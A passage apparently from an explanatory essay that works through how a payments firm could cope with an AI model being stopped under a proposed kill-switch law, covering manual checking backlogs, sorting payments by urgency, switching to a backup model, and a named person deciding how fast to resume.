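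Suppose the firm's staff can check 150 payments an hour by hand, in order of arrival, and its tolerance is that no payment should be more than 24 hours late. If 1,000 payments arrive each hour, a payment that arrives t hours after the stop has 1,000t payments ahead of it. Staff reach it about 6.7t hours after the stop, when it has waited about 5.7t hours. The wait reaches 24 hours for payments that arrive about four and a quarter hours after the stop, so the firm breaches its tolerance about 28 hours after the stop. The federal bill allows up to 48 hours for a request to reconsider and five days for an answer, so an appeal could easily come too late.

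Sorting payments by urgency would help more than checking them faster. If 100 of the 1,000 payments arriving each hour are wages or rent, staff who can check 150 an hour can handle all of those on time while the rest wait. This needs a rule that picks out wages and rent without the model. Instant euro payments would miss their ten-second limit whatever the staff did.

The firm could also switch to another provider's model. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio advises in ITPro against unnecessary dependence on one provider, and Darren Guccione of Keeper Security warns that smaller firms are more likely to rely on the same few models. The AI Kill Switch Act would have officials consider moving dependent work to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. A replacement may make different mistakes, so the firm has to test it beforehand with its own payments. A filter like Baheri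 and Wei's, which does not depend on the model behind it, would reduce that testing.

When the model returns after 24 hours, the firm has received 24,000 payments and checked 3,600. That leaves 20,400 waiting, and another 24,000 will arrive the next day. If the firm limits each day to 5% more than a normal day's total, and the payments are of similar size, 25,200 can go through that day and 19,200 must wait. Neither the government that lifts the order nor the provider that restores the model can know whether raising that limit is safe. That decision belongs to a named person at the firm, who should first get the bank's answer on every instruction that was outstanding when the model stopped.
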